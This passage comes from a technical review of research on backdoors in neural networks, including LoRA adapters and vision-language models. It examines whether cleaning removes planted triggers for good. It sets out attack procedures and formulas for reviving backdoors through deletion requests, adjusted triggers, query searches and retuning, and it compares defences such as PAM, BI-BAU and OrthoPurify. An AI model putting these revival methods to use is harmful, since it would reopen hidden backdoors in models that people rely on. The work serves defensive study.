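On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 28.3% before the deletion and between 78.2% and 92.7% after it, depending on which of five unlearning methods the service used. But the deletions were drastic, cutting accuracy on the forgotten images from 78.8% to between 0% and 17.6%. A network never trained on those images would still recognise most of them after training on others of the same class, so the unlearning must have destroyed much of the network's ability to recognise the class itself. A few people withdrawing their own photographs would not normally have that effect.

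Neither attack undoes a cleaning in the usual sense. In both, the attacker supplied the data that suppressed the backdoor, and so was entitled to have that data removed. In a cleaned model, the defender's fine-tuning suppresses the backdoor, and the attacker normally has no right to have the cleaning data removed. Arazzi and colleagues' backdoor was also never as dormant as a cleaned one, since its ASR of 28.3% is far above what a successful cleaning leaves.

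Both groups did run tests closer to the case of a cleaned model. Huang and colleagues report that deletion could still activate their backdoor after the service had applied defences that rebuild the model. Arazzi and colleagues applied I-BAU, the adversarial unlearning method, and found an ASR of 59.4% on CIFAR-10 after the deletion, compared with 92.7% without the defence. They give only the rate after deletion, so it is unclear whether I-BAU cleaned the network well and the deletion then revived the backdoor, or whether I-BAU cleaned it poorly.

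A deletion request can also undo a cleaning more simply, without a special attack. Suppose an owner cleans a network by fine-tuning but keeps the original training data, including the poisoned samples. If the owner later honours a deletion request by retraining from that data, this replaces the cleaned weights and restores the backdoor. The owner would have to clean the network again after every such request.

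### Adjusting the old trigger

An attacker who cannot change the weights at all has to work with the input. The re-activation attack of Zhu, Liang and Wu does this by searching for a small adjustment $\Delta$ to the old trigger $\xi$. Let $x_{\xi+\Delta}$ be an image carrying the adjusted trigger, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the cleaned model gives to class $k$ for that image. With $c$ as the attacker's class, the search solves

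$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_p\le\rho}\;\sum_{x}\Big[-\log p_c(x_{\xi+\Delta})\;-\;\lambda\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq c}\,p_k(x_{\xi+\Delta})\Big)\Big].$$

Minimising the first term raises the model's confidence in the attacker's class, and minimising the second lowers its confidence in the strongest competing class. Zhu, Liang and Wu weight the two terms equally ($\lambda=1$). The bound $\rho$ limits the adjustment. In the main tests, no pixel value could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 brightness steps. The sum runs over many triggered images, all with the same $\Delta$.

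With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how each pixel of $\Delta$ affects the sum. The attacker then repeatedly moves $\Delta$ a little in the direction that lowers the sum and cuts it back to the permitted size. Zhu, Liang and Wu gave the attacker 1,000 triggered images for this search.

An attacker who can only query the model cannot calculate which way to change $\Delta$ and has to guess. The search changes a randomly chosen square of $\Delta$, sends the altered images to the model, and keeps the change if the sum falls. The limit was 10,000 queries per image.

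The transfer version needs no access to the target before the attack. The attacker cleans several backdoored networks locally, finds a single $\Delta$ that works on all of them, and hopes that it also works on the target. Zhu, Liang and Wu split their six defences into two groups of three, searched for $\Delta$ on networks cleaned with one group, and then used it to attack networks cleaned with the other.

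The table gives CIFAR-10 results averaged over seven backdoors. NC is Neural Cleanse. The cell for FT-SAM's transfer results is empty because the preprint, evidently by mistake, repeats I-BAU's white-box figures in their place.

| Defence | Old trigger | White-box | Queries | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% | 99.2% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% | 99.5% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% | 85.2% |
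| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% | |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% | 80.6% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% | 70.3% |

Across the six defences, the average ASR is 17% with the old trigger, 60% with query access and 94% with white-box access. The 17% drops to 3.9% without NC and NAD, which left several backdoors working. The comparison with clean networks showed that an attacker could achieve much of this on a CIFAR-10 network that never had a backdoor.

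With white-box access, the attack success rate was above 85% in 41 of the 42 combinations of defence and backdoor. The exception was the Input-Aware backdoor after the I-BAU defence, where it was 21.8%.

The query version is far less reliable. For the LF backdoor, it worked on 89.3% of images after FT-SAM but only 1.2% after FST, compared with 5.4% for the old trigger. After NAD, the old LF trigger worked on 75.5% of images and the one found through queries on 17.0%. This is probably because the search starts from its own initial pattern rather than the unaltered trigger, and then gets stuck. An attacker would keep the old trigger in such cases, so the 60% average somewhat understates what an attacker with query access can achieve.

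If the attacker uses all 1,000 images and the full query allowance for each, the search takes ten million queries, which a commercial service would probably notice or at least charge for. The search could take far fewer, since the number of images made little difference to the query version in a test with the Blended backdoor. In their conference slides, Zhu, Liang and Wu say that a search starting from the old trigger finds a working pattern faster than one starting from nothing, so the old backdoor would benefit an attacker who pays by the query.

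The search also requires the model's score for each class. In this form it would not work against a service that returns only the predicted label, though other attacks on ordinary classifiers need only labels.

The transfer version beats the query version for all five defences where both have results, even though it requires the least access. This is partly because the attacker can read the weights of the home-made networks and so can calculate a direction instead of guessing. The test conditions were also more generous, as the attacker had five times as many triggered images and the limit applied to the overall size of $\Delta$ (a Euclidean length of 1) instead of to each pixel. This limit allows a smaller total change but lets the attacker concentrate it. If the whole change went into a 3×3 patch, which has 27 colour values, each value could change by about 0.19, nearly four times the limit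 in the other two versions.

More importantly, the attacker's own networks and the target seem to have been cleaned versions of the same backdoored network. That is realistic for a supplier who trained the network and kept a copy. An attacker who only planted poisoned pictures in a public dataset would not have that network's weights, and would have to train a separate backdoored network and hope that it resembled the victim's. These results do not show how well that would work.

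Zhu, Liang and Wu also attacked the image-caption model CLIP. They poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs so that triggered images matched "banana". The attacker searched for $\Delta$ without knowing what the victim would use the model for. On the model cleaned with CleanCLIP, the attack raised the average ASR on ImageNet photographs from 26.8% to 80.5% with white-box access and to 70.2% by transfer. The attacker's own model in the transfer test had been cleaned by plain fine-tuning. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that transfer worked so well because plain fine-tuning and CleanCLIP are similar defences.

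All these tests add $\Delta$ to a digital file, as an attacker who uploads pictures to a website could. The attacker in Gu and colleagues' street-sign example can easily put a yellow note on a stop sign, but would have trouble adding a faint pattern over the whole camera image.

### The Query-based Reactivation Attack

Min and colleagues designed the Query-based Reactivation Attack, which changes the input image, after conceding that changing the weights of a cleaned model "is not practical in a real-world threat model". The attacker runs the Retuning Attack on a copy of the cleaned network, observes what the retuning changed, and then alters the image to produce the same effect.

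Let $W_p$ be the weights of the cleaned network, $W_{ra}$ those of the retuned copy, in which the trigger works again, and $W_e$ those of an exactly purified network. A small network $\phi$, called the generator, takes an image $x$ and produces a perturbation for it. Min and colleagues train the generator's weights $\theta$ to minimise the average of

$$\mathcal{S}\big(f(W_{ra};x),\,f(W_p;x')\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(W_e;x'),\,y\big),\qquad x'=x+\epsilon\,\phi(\theta;x).$$

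$\mathcal{S}$ measures how far apart two outputs are, so the first term pushes the cleaned network's output on the perturbed image toward the retuned copy's output on the original. The second term, where $y$ is the image's label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, is the penalty that keeps the perturbation from working on a network without the backdoor. The factor $\epsilon$ limits each pixel's change to 16 of 255 steps, slightly more than Zhu, Liang and Wu allowed. Unlike their $\Delta$, the perturbation differs from image to image.

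The generator trains on 500 clean and 500 triggered images. Because the retuned copy still classifies clean images correctly, the generator also learns not to change how they are classified. In the tests, perturbed images without the trigger rarely ended up in the attacker's class, so the attack also depended on the trigger.

Min and colleagues raised the attack success rate by an average of 66.13 points on CIFAR-10 networks cleaned with five methods. They describe this as reactivating the backdoor "solely through model querying", but that is true only of the last step, when the attacker sends the finished image to the cleaned model.

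Before that step, the attacker needs all three networks in the formula. Making the retuned copy requires the cleaned network's weights, since retuning starts from them. Training the generator by gradient descent also requires those weights, to compute how the cleaned network's output changes with each pixel. (An attacker could try to estimate this from queries, but Min and colleagues describe no such procedure.) Making the exactly purified network requires the trigger and the original backdoored network, which an attacker who trained that network would have. The 66-point result therefore belongs with white-box attacks that alter only inputs, along with the white-box version of Zhu, Liang and Wu's attack.

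A second experiment is more relevant to an attacker who never sees the cleaned weights. Min and colleagues trained a generator against one defence and used its perturbations on networks cleaned with the others. The average ASR was 32.1%, well above the few per cent that the old trigger achieves on those networks but less than half of what the attack achieves when the generator is trained on the target itself.

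The 32.1% rate is also much lower than the 70% to 99.5% that Zhu, Liang and Wu report for transfer. One reason may be that their attacker practised on three cleaned networks at once, while Min and colleagues' generator had only one. Another may be that Zhu, Liang and Wu's attack lacks the penalty term, so their transfer figures include ordinary adversarial effects. They published no transfer results for clean networks. If the missing penalty term does explain the gap, 32.1% is the better estimate of the success rate that the leftover backdoor itself gives an attacker without access. That rate would be enough for an attacker who can try several photographs and needs only one to succeed.

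The attack also depends on successful retuning. When Min and colleagues tested it on other architectures and poison ratios, they left out cleaned networks whose ASR had stayed low after retuning, because the generator then has no working backdoor to imitate. Averages from these tests would therefore apply only to networks on which the Retuning Attack had already succeeded.

### Adding noise to queries

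A defender who runs the model as a service can add random noise to every incoming image. The query search checks whether a small change to $\Delta$ makes the model slightly more likely to predict the attacker's class, and noise makes that check less reliable. Zhu, Liang and Wu tested this defence on networks cleaned with FST, FT-SAM, I-BAU and SAU. The table shows averages over the four networks, with the noise on the same scale as the attacker's limit of 0.05.

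| Noise | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.0% | 80.8% |
| 0.02 | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| 0.03 | 83.0% | 75.7% |
| 0.04 | 76.4% | 66.4% |
| 0.05 | 68.3% | 65.4% |

Adding noise is a poor defense because it lowered clean accuracy more than the attack success rate (ASR) in all four networks. Between the lowest and highest noise levels, clean accuracy fell by 21 to 24 points. For I-BAU, it fell by almost 21 points, while the ASR fell by less than six.

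Judging by these numbers, Zhu, Liang and Wu overstate their attack's weakness to noise. They write that the attacks fail at larger noise levels and list noisy queries among the main limitations, yet the ASR was at least 56.7% in every network even under the strongest noise. The figures probably come from the Blended backdoor alone, because the noiseless result for FT-SAM, 87.29%, matches the Blended result in the main experiment. Blended's trigger covers the whole image, so triggers confined to a few pixels might react differently. More generally, according to the slides, both the original trigger and the adjusted one withstand random noise better than a universal perturbation built from scratch.

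Capping the number of queries, or returning only the predicted class, would hinder the search for $\Delta$ without reducing accuracy. But neither measure would affect an attacker who found $\Delta$ using their own copies of the model and sends the service only the finished image.

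## Whether cleaning can be made to last

The cleaning methods that failed the Retuning Attack were designed to lower the attack success rate (ASR), not to keep it low under further training. A third possible view is therefore that re-injection exposes weak cleaning methods, and that a defence designed to resist it could last. Exact purification gives this view some support, because networks trained on the real trigger with correct labels mostly resist retuning. It is still unclear how closely a defender who doesn't know the trigger can match exact purification, and how much clean accuracy the model would lose.

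### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) after finding that ordinary cleaning leaves a network too close to its backdoored weights. The defender needs a small clean dataset and some images carrying reconstructed triggers with their correct labels. Min and colleagues took the reconstructed triggers from BTI-DBF. Let $W_0$ be the backdoored weights, $W_i$ the current ones and $\eta$ the learning rate. Training starts at $W_0$ and repeats four steps:

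1. Find the direction from the current weights back to the backdoored ones, $W_0-W_i$.
2. Move a distance $\rho$ in that direction, to a temporary set of weights
$$\tilde W_i = W_i+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W_i}{\|W_0-W_i\|_2}.$$
3. Compute the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ at $\tilde W_i$, on a batch of clean images and images with reconstructed triggers.
4. Discard the temporary weights and apply that gradient to the current ones:
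$$W_{i+1}=W_i-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\tilde W_i).$$

A network with a single weight shows why this helps. Suppose the backdoored value is 0 and the trigger works at any value below 1. Ordinary cleaning can stop once the weight is just past 1. With $\rho=0.5$, PAM computes the gradient at a point half a unit closer to 0, so it keeps moving the weight until it is past 1.5. An attacker whose retuning can shift the weight by 0.3 would then restore the backdoor after ordinary cleaning but not after PAM.

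FT-SAM also takes its gradient at shifted weights, but PAM shifts them towards values at which the backdoor certainly works.

At the first step of training, $W_1$ equals $W_0$, so the direction in the formula is undefined, and the published algorithm has no rule for this case. In later steps, as long as the weights are less than $\rho$ from $W_0$, the temporary step overshoots $W_0$ instead of landing between $W_0$ and the current weights.

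Min and colleagues tested PAM with their own Retuning Attack. The table gives averages over three or four backdoors at a poison ratio of 5%.

| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy before PAM | Clean accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.57% | 92.68% | 2.24% | 4.55% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.14% | 92.38% | 1.23% | 4.97% |
| DenseNet-161, CIFAR-10 | 89.60% | 87.76% | 1.43% | 4.52% |
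| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.83% | 75.56% | 0.21% | 0.95% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 73.10% | 68.23% | 1.56% | 7.48% |

These figures are far better than the 84% to 98% that the five earlier methods averaged after retuning on CIFAR-10. They are less favourable than the paper's summary, which gives an average ASR below 4.5% across the three datasets and a loss of about two points of clean accuracy. The ASR figure holds only if one pools the three ResNet-18 results, which gives 4.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, the hardest of the three datasets, PAM reduced accuracy by almost five points, and the SSBA backdoor's ASR rose back to 14.3%.

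The CIFAR-10 tests on ResNet-18 also varied $\rho$ by attack, using 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and LC. A real defender would not know which attack to tune for. Min and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a set floor, such as 92%, which requires no knowledge of the attack. They also found that results change little once $\rho$ exceeds 0.3, so tuning $\rho$ to each attack probably didn't help much.

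### A second group's test of PAM

Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared PAM with their own defence, BI-BAU, and got much worse results for PAM than Min and colleagues did. Both groups used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, but Zhu and colleagues tested ten attacks instead of four. PAM's average ASR was 12.9% before retuning and 45.2% after it.

They blame PAM's dependence on the triggers that BTI-DBF reconstructs. If these differ too much from the real trigger, PAM trains the network to ignore the wrong pattern. Reconstruction is hardest for attacks with "low orthogonality". In most attacks, learning the backdoor and learning the ordinary task push the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so a defender can change one without disturbing the other. In a low-orthogonality attack these directions overlap, because the trigger resembles features that the network needs for clean images.

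The explanation fits three of the attacks well. After retuning, the ASR on models cleaned with PAM was 82.5% for Refool, 72.7% for Narcissus and 69.6% for SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern to images of the target class. The explanation does not fit BadNets, whose small fixed patch should be among the easiest triggers to reconstruct. The ASR for BadNets returned to 58.1%, compared with 3.9% in Min and colleagues' test. Yet Zhu and colleagues list BadNets among the attacks that PAM resists well.

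The two groups may have used different retuning sets, as the replication of the Retuning Attack suggested, and a different $\rho$ could also matter. Zhu and colleagues had an interest in a strong result for their own method. Still, the defence is not yet dependable, because it held BadNets at 4% in one laboratory and 58% in another.

### BI-BAU and complete unlearning

BI-BAU stands for Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning. Zhu and colleagues start from a definition of what a perfect cleaning would achieve. They describe a cleaned network as having learned three tasks in sequence, the clean task, the backdoor and the unlearning, which leave it with weights $\theta_c$, $\theta_b$ and $\theta_u$ respectively. The unlearning is complete if

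$$f(x;\theta_u)=f(x;\theta_c)$$

for every clean input $x$ and every triggered one. The cleaned network must therefore give the same outputs as a network that learned only the clean task.

To find out what kind of training would achieve this, they treat the network's output as a linear function of its weights, an approximation that works best for very wide networks. The difference between the cleaned and the clean network is then

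$$f(x;\theta_u)-f(x;\theta_c)\approx\langle\nabla f_0(x),\,\theta_u-\theta_b\rangle+\langle\nabla f_0(x),\,\theta_b-\theta_c\rangle,$$

where $\nabla f_0(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at the start of training. On triggered inputs, the term containing $\theta_b-\theta_c$ is the effect of the backdoor, and the unlearning has to cancel it. Moving the weights back along $\theta_b-\theta_c$ does so.

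Training on an example moves the weights along that example's gradient. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the unlearning examples should have gradients parallel to $\theta_b-\theta_c$, so that training on them undoes the backdoor. The gradients should also be perpendicular to the weight change that the clean task produced, so that the network doesn't forget the clean task.

This theory has two weaknesses. First, a poisoned network learns the clean task and the backdoor together, not one after the other. Zhu and colleagues justify separating them by arguing that the two tasks hardly interact, and they offer an experiment in support. But the tasks interact in low-orthogonality attacks, which BI-BAU is especially meant to handle. Second, the definition concerns only outputs. A network could match a clean one on every image and still keep something in its weights that makes the backdoor quick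 to relearn, so meeting the definition would not guarantee resistance to re-injection.

In practice the defender has neither the trigger nor the clean weights $\theta_c$. BI-BAU therefore alternates between two steps:

1. For each clean image, search for a small change that makes the original backdoored network choose the attacker's class, while the network under repair still recognises the object. The network under repair stands in for the unknown clean one. Extra terms in the search favour changes that align with the backdoor and disturb the clean features little.
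2. Train the network under repair to classify the changed images correctly, with penalties that protect the weights most important for clean images and encourage movement away from the backdoored weights.

One of the two versions of BI-BAU assumes that the defender knows the attacker's class. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for the version without this assumption, because it did slightly better on ResNet-18.

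### BI-BAU after re-injection

The table gives the ASR after retuning on CIFAR-10 in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The "real trigger" column is for their idealised defender, who fine-tunes with the attacker's trigger. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch are attacks designed to evade defences by leaving the correct label on some triggered images and using a weaker trigger in training than at test time.

| Attack | Real trigger | PAM | BI-BAU |
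|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0% | 58.1% | 3.6% |
| Blended | 0.0% | 20.0% | 4.3% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 19.4% | 12.8% |
| Input-Aware | 0.8% | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| ISSBA | 26.1% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Refool | 70.8% | 82.5% | 11.6% |
| SIG | 0.0% | 69.6% | 33.8% |
| Narcissus | 2.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.0% | 72.5% | 4.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.0% | 45.6% | 19.0% |
| Average | 10.0% | 45.2% | 12.5% |

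BI-BAU is clearly the best of the realistic defences in this comparison. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it removes backdoors almost completely, but the ASR it leaves for SIG and Narcissus is too high to call the removal complete. Its average ASR is close to the idealised defender's mainly because the idealised defender did badly on Refool and ISSBA. On the other eight attacks, the idealised defender averaged 0.4% and BI-BAU 13.3%. BI-BAU also reduced clean accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%, while the idealised defender reduced it to 87.4%.

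The most convincing evidence for the method comes from a test in which Zhu and colleagues removed parts of it. Averaged over four attacks, plain adversarial training left an ASR of 65.7% after retuning. Adding only the terms that protect clean accuracy raised this to 74.6%, while adding only the terms that align the training with the backdoor lowered it to 6.8%, and adding both lowered it to 5.5%. The alignment terms therefore account for most of the reduction, as the theory predicts.

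BI-BAU's low backdoor existence coefficient, which Zhu and colleagues also cite as a sign of deep removal, is much weaker evidence. For WaNet, BI-BAU and shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) had nearly the same rescaled coefficient (0.1764 and 0.1765), yet retuning restored the backdoor to 12.8% after BI-BAU and to 96.1% after SAU.

BI-BAU lasted less reliably on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. After retuning, the average ASR was 18.5% when the defender knew the attacker's class and 19.3% otherwise. Which backdoor came back depended on whether the defender knew the class. The ASR for BadNets was 0.8% with the class known and 55.0% without it, while for Input-Aware it was 47.7% and 10.4%. In discussing this experiment, Zhu and colleagues quote only the lower averages from the Query-based Reactivation Attack, 5.1% and 10.3%.

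Zhu and colleagues also designed attacks against BI-BAU itself. During poisoning, the attacker pulls the network's internal features for triggered images towards those of ordinary images in the target class, so that the backdoor and the clean task overlap as much as possible. The ASR after retuning averaged only 7.7%, but cleaning cut clean accuracy from 92.4% to 74.8%. Zhu and colleagues call this loss moderate, although the network misclassifies one image in four. An attacker who expects BI-BAU can thus make cleaning greatly reduce the network's accuracy, even if the backdoor does not survive. Zhu and colleagues accept that a stronger overlap might defeat the defence altogether.

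### Invertible pruning masks

Pruning might seem more likely to last than retraining, since it removes parts of the network instead of adjusting them. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) try to locate the backdoor more precisely by learning a pruning mask that should remove the backdoor and keep the clean task, while its inverse should do the opposite. If the network under the inverse mask still responds to likely triggers, the method has probably found the parts responsible for the backdoor.

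Each channel of the network has a pruning value $a$ and a sharing value $s$, both between 0 and 1. The mask $a'$ and its inverse $\bar a'$ are

$$a'=\sigma\big(k(a-\tfrac12)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(\tfrac12-a)\big),\qquad \bar a'=\sigma\big(k(\tfrac12-a)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(a-\tfrac12)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and a large $k$ makes it nearly a switch between 0 and 1. If $s$ is close to 1, both masks keep the channel. If $s$ is close to 0, only one of them does, depending on whether $a$ is above or below one half. Without shared channels, the two masks would have to split the network into two separately working halves.

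The method left a much lower ASR than earlier pruning methods over 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poison ratio. With 100 clean images per class, the median was 4.2%, compared with 16.7% for adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), but the method lost 6.5% of the original clean accuracy and ANP lost almost none. But on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, BadNets kept an ASR of 63% even with 100 clean images per class, although Dunnett and colleagues write that performance there closely matches the other datasets. On a vision transformer, Input-Aware kept an ASR of at least 67%. The cleaning failed in these cases, so they can't be used to test whether it lasts.

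### Removing hijacked directions from vision-language models

Large models give the defender an advantage that the image classifiers did not, because the weights from before the suspect fine-tuning are often public. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* presents OrthoPurify, a defence that uses them. Let $W_{\text{pre}}$ be a public weight matrix, $W_{\text{bd}}$ the backdoored version and $\Delta W=W_{\text{bd}}-W_{\text{pre}}$ the change between them. The method works as follows:

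1. Fine-tune the public model for eight steps on 64 clean samples, to get a rough idea of what a harmless change looks like.
2. In each matrix, find the ten main input directions of $\Delta W$ and of the harmless change.
3. Compare the two sets. Any direction of $\Delta W$ at an angle of more than 50° to the harmless ones counts as hijacked by the backdoor.
4. Collect the hijacked directions as the columns of a matrix $D$ and remove them:
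$$W_{\text{pur}}=W_{\text{bd}}-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}.$$

The columns of $D$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so $D^{\top}D=I$ and

$$W_{\text{pur}}D=W_{\text{bd}}D-\Delta W D=W_{\text{pre}}D.$$

Along the hijacked directions, each layer goes back to what it did before fine-tuning. In all perpendicular directions it keeps what it learned.

Yang and colleagues report an ASR of 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. The case they timed took 46 seconds of computing. The result depends on which directions are removed. When they removed the same number of directions at random from the ten main ones, the average ASR stayed between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack.

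In a re-poisoning test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack success rate rose much more slowly in models cleaned with OrthoPurify than in those cleaned with the pruning defences Fine-Pruning and CLP. The test used two attacks, BadNets and TrojVLM, the second of which was designed for vision-language models.

The comparison with CLP is uninformative because CLP had never removed the backdoors, leaving an ASR of 60% for BadNets and 51% for TrojVLM. Fine-Pruning is the fairer benchmark because it had reduced those rates to 0.6% and 3.7%. Yang and colleagues conclude that OrthoPurify forces the attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. The test lacks the clean control needed to show this, although the researchers had harmless fine-tuned models available and used some to check that OrthoPurify does little damage to a clean model.

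### What removing weights can achieve

Fu and Gao included clean controls in their work on LoRA adapters. They argue that removing weights can give only limited protection. Retraining on five poisoned examples undid their own projection.

One reason is that the projection changed only half of the adapter. The adapter adds $\beta BAz$ to a layer's output for an input $z$. If $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to that output, the gradient for $B$ on one example is

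$$\nabla_B\mathcal{L}=\beta\,g\,(Az)^{\top}.$$

Removing a direction $u$ from $B$ does not change $A$, so $Az$ still responds to the trigger. If the attacker continues training the same adapter, the first update restores a component along $u$ proportional to $u^{\top}g\,(Az)^{\top}$. Fu and Gao found that the erased direction received 3.5% of the squared gradient on average, about 31 times as much as a random direction.

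The improved method, Dual-Subspace Erasure, removes six directions from both $A$ and $B$. Since the adapter has a rank of eight, at most two directions remain. The attack success rate was 0% after one epoch of training on the five poisoned examples and 100% after two.

Fu and Gao argue that no method that only removes weights can do better, because removing the whole adapter leaves the base model, which learns the backdoor in two epochs. They checked this by setting $B$ to zero. The result matched the base model almost exactly, with an ASR of 0% after one epoch and 100% after two.

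The argument assumes that a defender cannot remove the backdoor without also removing most of what the adapter learned from harmless data. A defender who could do so would be left with a harmless adapter, which resists re-injection better than the base model does. Fu and Gao's measurements suggest that separating the backdoor from the harmless learning is hard in a small adapter. The squared cosine between the main directions of the trigger's effect and the adapter's normal output averaged 0.55, where 0 would mean perpendicular. OrthoPurify's hijacked directions were more than 70° from the harmless ones, so a clean separation may be easier in larger matrices.

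To get past this limit, Fu and Gao use benign anchoring, which fills the six empty directions with the main components of a harmless adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples. In the larger test, with 50 prompts and three random seeds, the ASR was 1.3% after one epoch and 43.3% after two. In the 12-prompt test, it was 0% after one epoch, 25% after two and 100% after three. Anchoring therefore delays the backdoor's return by about an epoch.

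The harmless adapter alone does as well, with an ASR of 42% after two epochs in the larger test, and the anchored adapter consists mostly of that adapter. The overall size of the weight change is 1.28 after erasure and 9.89 after anchoring. The remains of the original adapter and the harmless adapter are perpendicular, so their squared sizes add up, and the original adapter contributes under 2% of the total squared size. A user who wanted the original adapter for a particular skill might find little of it left. With a harmless adapter trained on only 100 examples, which is easier to obtain, the ASR after two epochs was 81%.

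The protection also varies with the trigger and the model. When the trigger was a sentence structure or a combination of two phrases, the attack success rate reached 100% after two epochs even with anchoring. On InternLM2.5-1.8B, erasure without anchoring failed after one epoch.

### How often defences face a re-injection test, and who runs it

In a survey of 183 papers, Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test backdoor defences against an attacker who knows the defence. They recorded details such as the attacks and poison ratios, but not whether anyone retrained the cleaned model on triggered samples, so the survey does not show how often researchers test for re-injection. About four fifths of the papers date from 2024 or earlier, so most of the researchers could not have used the Retuning Attack, which Min and colleagues presented at the end of 2024.

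Newer papers are inconsistent in testing whether cleaning lasts. Dunnett and colleagues test against Zhu, Liang and Wu's re-activation attack, which alters the input, but list no test in which the attacker retrains the network. Fu and Gao write that four recent defences that edit weight directions, including OrthoPurify, report only the attack success rate immediately after cleaning. They are wrong about OrthoPurify, because its paper includes a re-poisoning test in an appendix.

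Fu and Gao ran the missing test on the other three methods. NEEDLE removes the trigger's direction only where it does not overlap with the adapter's normal output, and LoRA-Patch steers an adapter towards its normal behaviour. After one epoch of retraining on five poisoned examples, the ASR was 100% for both. It was 92% to 97% for a projection by Li and Kim that removes one direction from each side of the adapter. The base model's ASR was still 0%. NEEDLE had left an ASR of 58% before the retraining, so only the other two results show a successful cleaning that did not last.

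In nearly all these experiments, the testers had designed one of the defences being tested. The favourable re-injection results for BI-BAU, OrthoPurify and Dual-Subspace Erasure come from their own designers, who also chose how many triggered samples and epochs the attacker got. Two groups tested PAM, and its average ASR after retuning was ten times as high in the test its designers did not run.

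## Whether cleaning raises or lowers membership leakage

Cleaning changes a model's weights, so it may raise or lower how much the model reveals about its training records. Leakage could rise because fine-tuning on clean data involves more passes over real records, and each pass gives the network another chance to memorise their details. Sha and colleagues expected a rise before they ran their test. But super-fine-tuning relies on learning rates high enough to damage what the network has learned about the trigger. If those rates also damage what it has memorised about individual records, leakage should fall.

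### A direct test from 2022

In Sha and colleagues' membership test, the cleaning set was a clean copy of the original training set, so cleaning added no new people to the data. The attacker had only black-box access, but also had a large sample of records known to be members or non-members. Few real attackers have such a sample, and the researchers gave the attacker one to estimate the worst case.

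For CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images, the procedure works out as follows:

1. The attacker takes 5,000 test images, which the network has never trained on, and 5,000 training images.
2. The attacker sends all of them to the network and labels each output "member" or "non-member".
3. The attacker trains a small three-layer neural network to tell the two kinds of output apart.
4. The researchers test this attack network on the other 5,000 test images and 5,000 different training images.

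For the BadNets network, the accuracy of the membership inference attack fell from 61.8% before super-fine-tuning to 56.9% after it. Sha and colleagues report a fall in almost all their other cases, but they quote no other before-and-after figures for super-fine-tuning.

The fall is too large to come from the choice of test images, since with 10,000 of them chance moves each accuracy by only about half a percentage point. But two networks trained in the same way can also leak different amounts, and the quoted figures don't include the spread over repeated training runs.

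If anything, the design may understate how much leakage fell after cleaning. A tenth of the training images carried the trigger and a wrong label during the original training, and the network was trained on their clean versions only during cleaning. If the researchers queried the clean versions, some images counted as members were partly new to the backdoored network and so harder to identify as members, which would have lowered the leakage measured before cleaning.

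With anti-backdoor learning (ABL), the membership inference attack's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 81.5% for Blended but fell from 72.6% to 65.3% for LF. ABL trains a new network instead of cleaning a finished one, so these figures compare two separately trained networks and don't show how fine-tuning affects leakage.

### What the fall means for one person's record

Because guessing already gives 50%, a more informative measure is the attacker's advantage over chance, which Khalil and colleagues define as

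$$A = 2\times\text{accuracy}-1.$$

On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, accuracy is the average of the true positive rate (TPR) and one minus the false positive rate (FPR). Substituting this gives

$$A = \text{TPR}-\text{FPR}.$$

The advantage is the fraction of members the attack labels "member" minus the fraction of non-members it labels "member". It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

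| Backdoor on CIFAR-10 | Defence | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Super-fine-tuning | 0.236 | 0.138 |
| Blended | ABL | 0.530 | 0.630 |
| LF | ABL | 0.452 | 0.306 |

Super-fine-tuning removed about two fifths of the attacker's advantage against the BadNets network, which is more than a drop from 61.8% to 56.9% suggests.

For a typical person, though, the attack was weak even before the cleaning. Suppose it produces false positives and false negatives at the same rate, and an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. If the attack then labels the record "member", that chance rises to 1.6% with the backdoored network and 1.3% with the cleaned one. If the attacker starts at 50%, it rises to 62% and 57%, respectively.

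### Why leakage might have fallen

The result surprised Sha and colleagues, since earlier research had found that more training epochs make membership inference easier. They suspect that super-fine-tuning improves generalisation, so the network treats new images more like its training images, which makes the two harder for an attacker to tell apart. They did not test this. A test would compare the gap between training and test accuracy before and after cleaning, but they give no training accuracies alongside the attack results.

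Later results from Khalil and colleagues make the explanation plausible. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network with two standard remedies for overfitting (a penalty on large weights, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training). Test accuracy rose from 87.9% to 91.8%, and the attacker's advantage fell from 0.221 to 0.154, a somewhat smaller fall than in the BadNets test.

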